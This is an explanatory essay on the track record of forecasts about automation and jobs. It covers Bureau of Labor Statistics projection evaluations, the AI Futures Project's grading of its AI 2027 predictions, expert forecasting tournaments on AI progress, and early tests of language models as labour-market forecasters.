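Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that from 2019 to 2024 employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better than both. The gap between the high-risk and moderate-risk groups depends largely on one occupation. The study matched only 70 occupations, and the high-risk average appears to give each one equal weight, however many people work in it. Employment of fashion and other models rose by 131%, and without them the high-risk average would also be a fall of about 6%.

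The scores therefore predicted the direction of change roughly correctly but gave little indication of its speed. Direction is harder to judge for single occupations. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs* reports a study by Michael Handel, a sociologist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, of 11 occupations that seemed to be at risk from AI. Employment in them grew by 13.9% on average between 2008 and 2018, and employment of interpreters and translators grew by 49.4%. The growth in translation jobs is compatible with Frey's later estimate that machine translation slowed it.

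### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics checks its own ten-year projections, which makes them the longest useful record. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the bureau correctly predicted whether employment would grow or decline from 2014 to 2024 for 86% of occupational groups. But only four of the 22 major groups declined, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right 82% of the time.

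The projections were much less accurate about the size of the change. The Bureau projected average growth of 6.5% across occupations, but the actual figure was 12.9%. It attributes the gap to the recoveries from the 2007–2009 recession and the pandemic, which its projections leave out by assuming steady growth and full employment.

The evaluation also compares the projections with a simple rule that every occupation keeps its share of employment. The error is the sum of the differences between projected and actual shares.

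| Projections for 2024 | Bureau's error | Simple rule's error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major occupational groups | 9.6 | 11.5 | 0.17 |
| Detailed occupations | 19.6 | 21.1 | 0.07 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts were slightly more accurate than a rule that holds each occupation's share of employment fixed. A rule that extends each occupation's recent growth may be harder to beat. Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025) describes a study in which the economist Maxim Massenkoff used a language model to turn 80 years of the Bureau's written outlooks into numbers. Occupations that the Bureau expected to grow strongly did grow more than the others, but its forecasts were not much better than extending the previous decade's growth. Massenkoff infers that jobs usually disappear over decades, not years.

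Earlier reviews found similarly mixed results. Veneri (1997) reported that the Bureau had projected the right direction of change to 1995 for all nine major groups, but that its figures were too low for six of them. The Bureau also published how often it had correctly picked the occupations that would grow faster than the whole economy. The rate was 58% for the projections to 2014, 52% for those to 2018, which is close to a coin toss, and 67% for those to 2022.

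None of these reviews covers many independent trials. *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005), which examined 1989 projections for 2000, noted that it judged a single target year and that no other organisation had made comparable projections. A recession in the target year can make a good method look bad. The record also comes from ordinary decades, so it is good evidence that forecasters should start from the trend but weaker evidence that the trend will hold as AI takes effect.

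### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from the scenario *AI 2027*. It expressed each result as a percentage of the predicted pace, so a milestone expected after six months that arrives after nine scores 67%. By the group's preferred calculation, AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The result depends on how the predictions are combined. Averages across categories gave 58% to 66%, while averages across individual predictions gave 75% or 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on pace, and averaging by category was meant to keep it from dominating. That is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the weights had been fixed before the results were known.

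One grade depends on which version of the forecast is used. The length of programming task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Another grade changed because the authors lowered their starting estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one author explains that the pace of only 17% for this item mostly reflects that revision.

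The forecasts were too high for coding test scores and too low for revenue. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was expected to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was expected to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. In a separate survey, forecasters predicted a best score of 88% on the same test by the end of 2025, against an actual 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Checking only one of these measures would have wrongly suggested that forecasters were consistently too optimistic or too cautious about AI.

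The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though they admit that some described what was already true at publication. They wrongly expected one American company to lead the others by three to nine months, and they now put the lead at zero to two months. Wording caused trouble here too. One reader objected that the scenario had companies updating their models "frequently" without defining the word.

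Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group should not change their views much after overestimating benchmark scores, but that some individuals should. People who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, so the results are stronger evidence against their views.

Expert forecasters have also greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. Both these forecasts and those in the scenario mostly concern capability, so neither record shows how well anybody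 predicts AI's effects on employment.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models could build a track record faster, because researchers can give them thousands of past questions in a day. Some researchers have begun to test them on labour markets, using an index of American job postings by sector and a set of projections of how AI will change occupations. Structured instructions made the models' forecasts more stable, and asking a model to play a particular role improved its forecasts of short-term trends. Accuracy varied a lot between sectors and time spans.

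A stable forecast can be wrong every time, so stability is weak evidence of accuracy. Matching the projections is also weak evidence, because it only shows that a model's forecasts agree with other forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. The job postings are real outcomes, but the model's training data may have included information about them. Researchers try to prevent this by testing only on periods after the training data ends. For a new model, that leaves a few months of postings, which currently don't include a recession.
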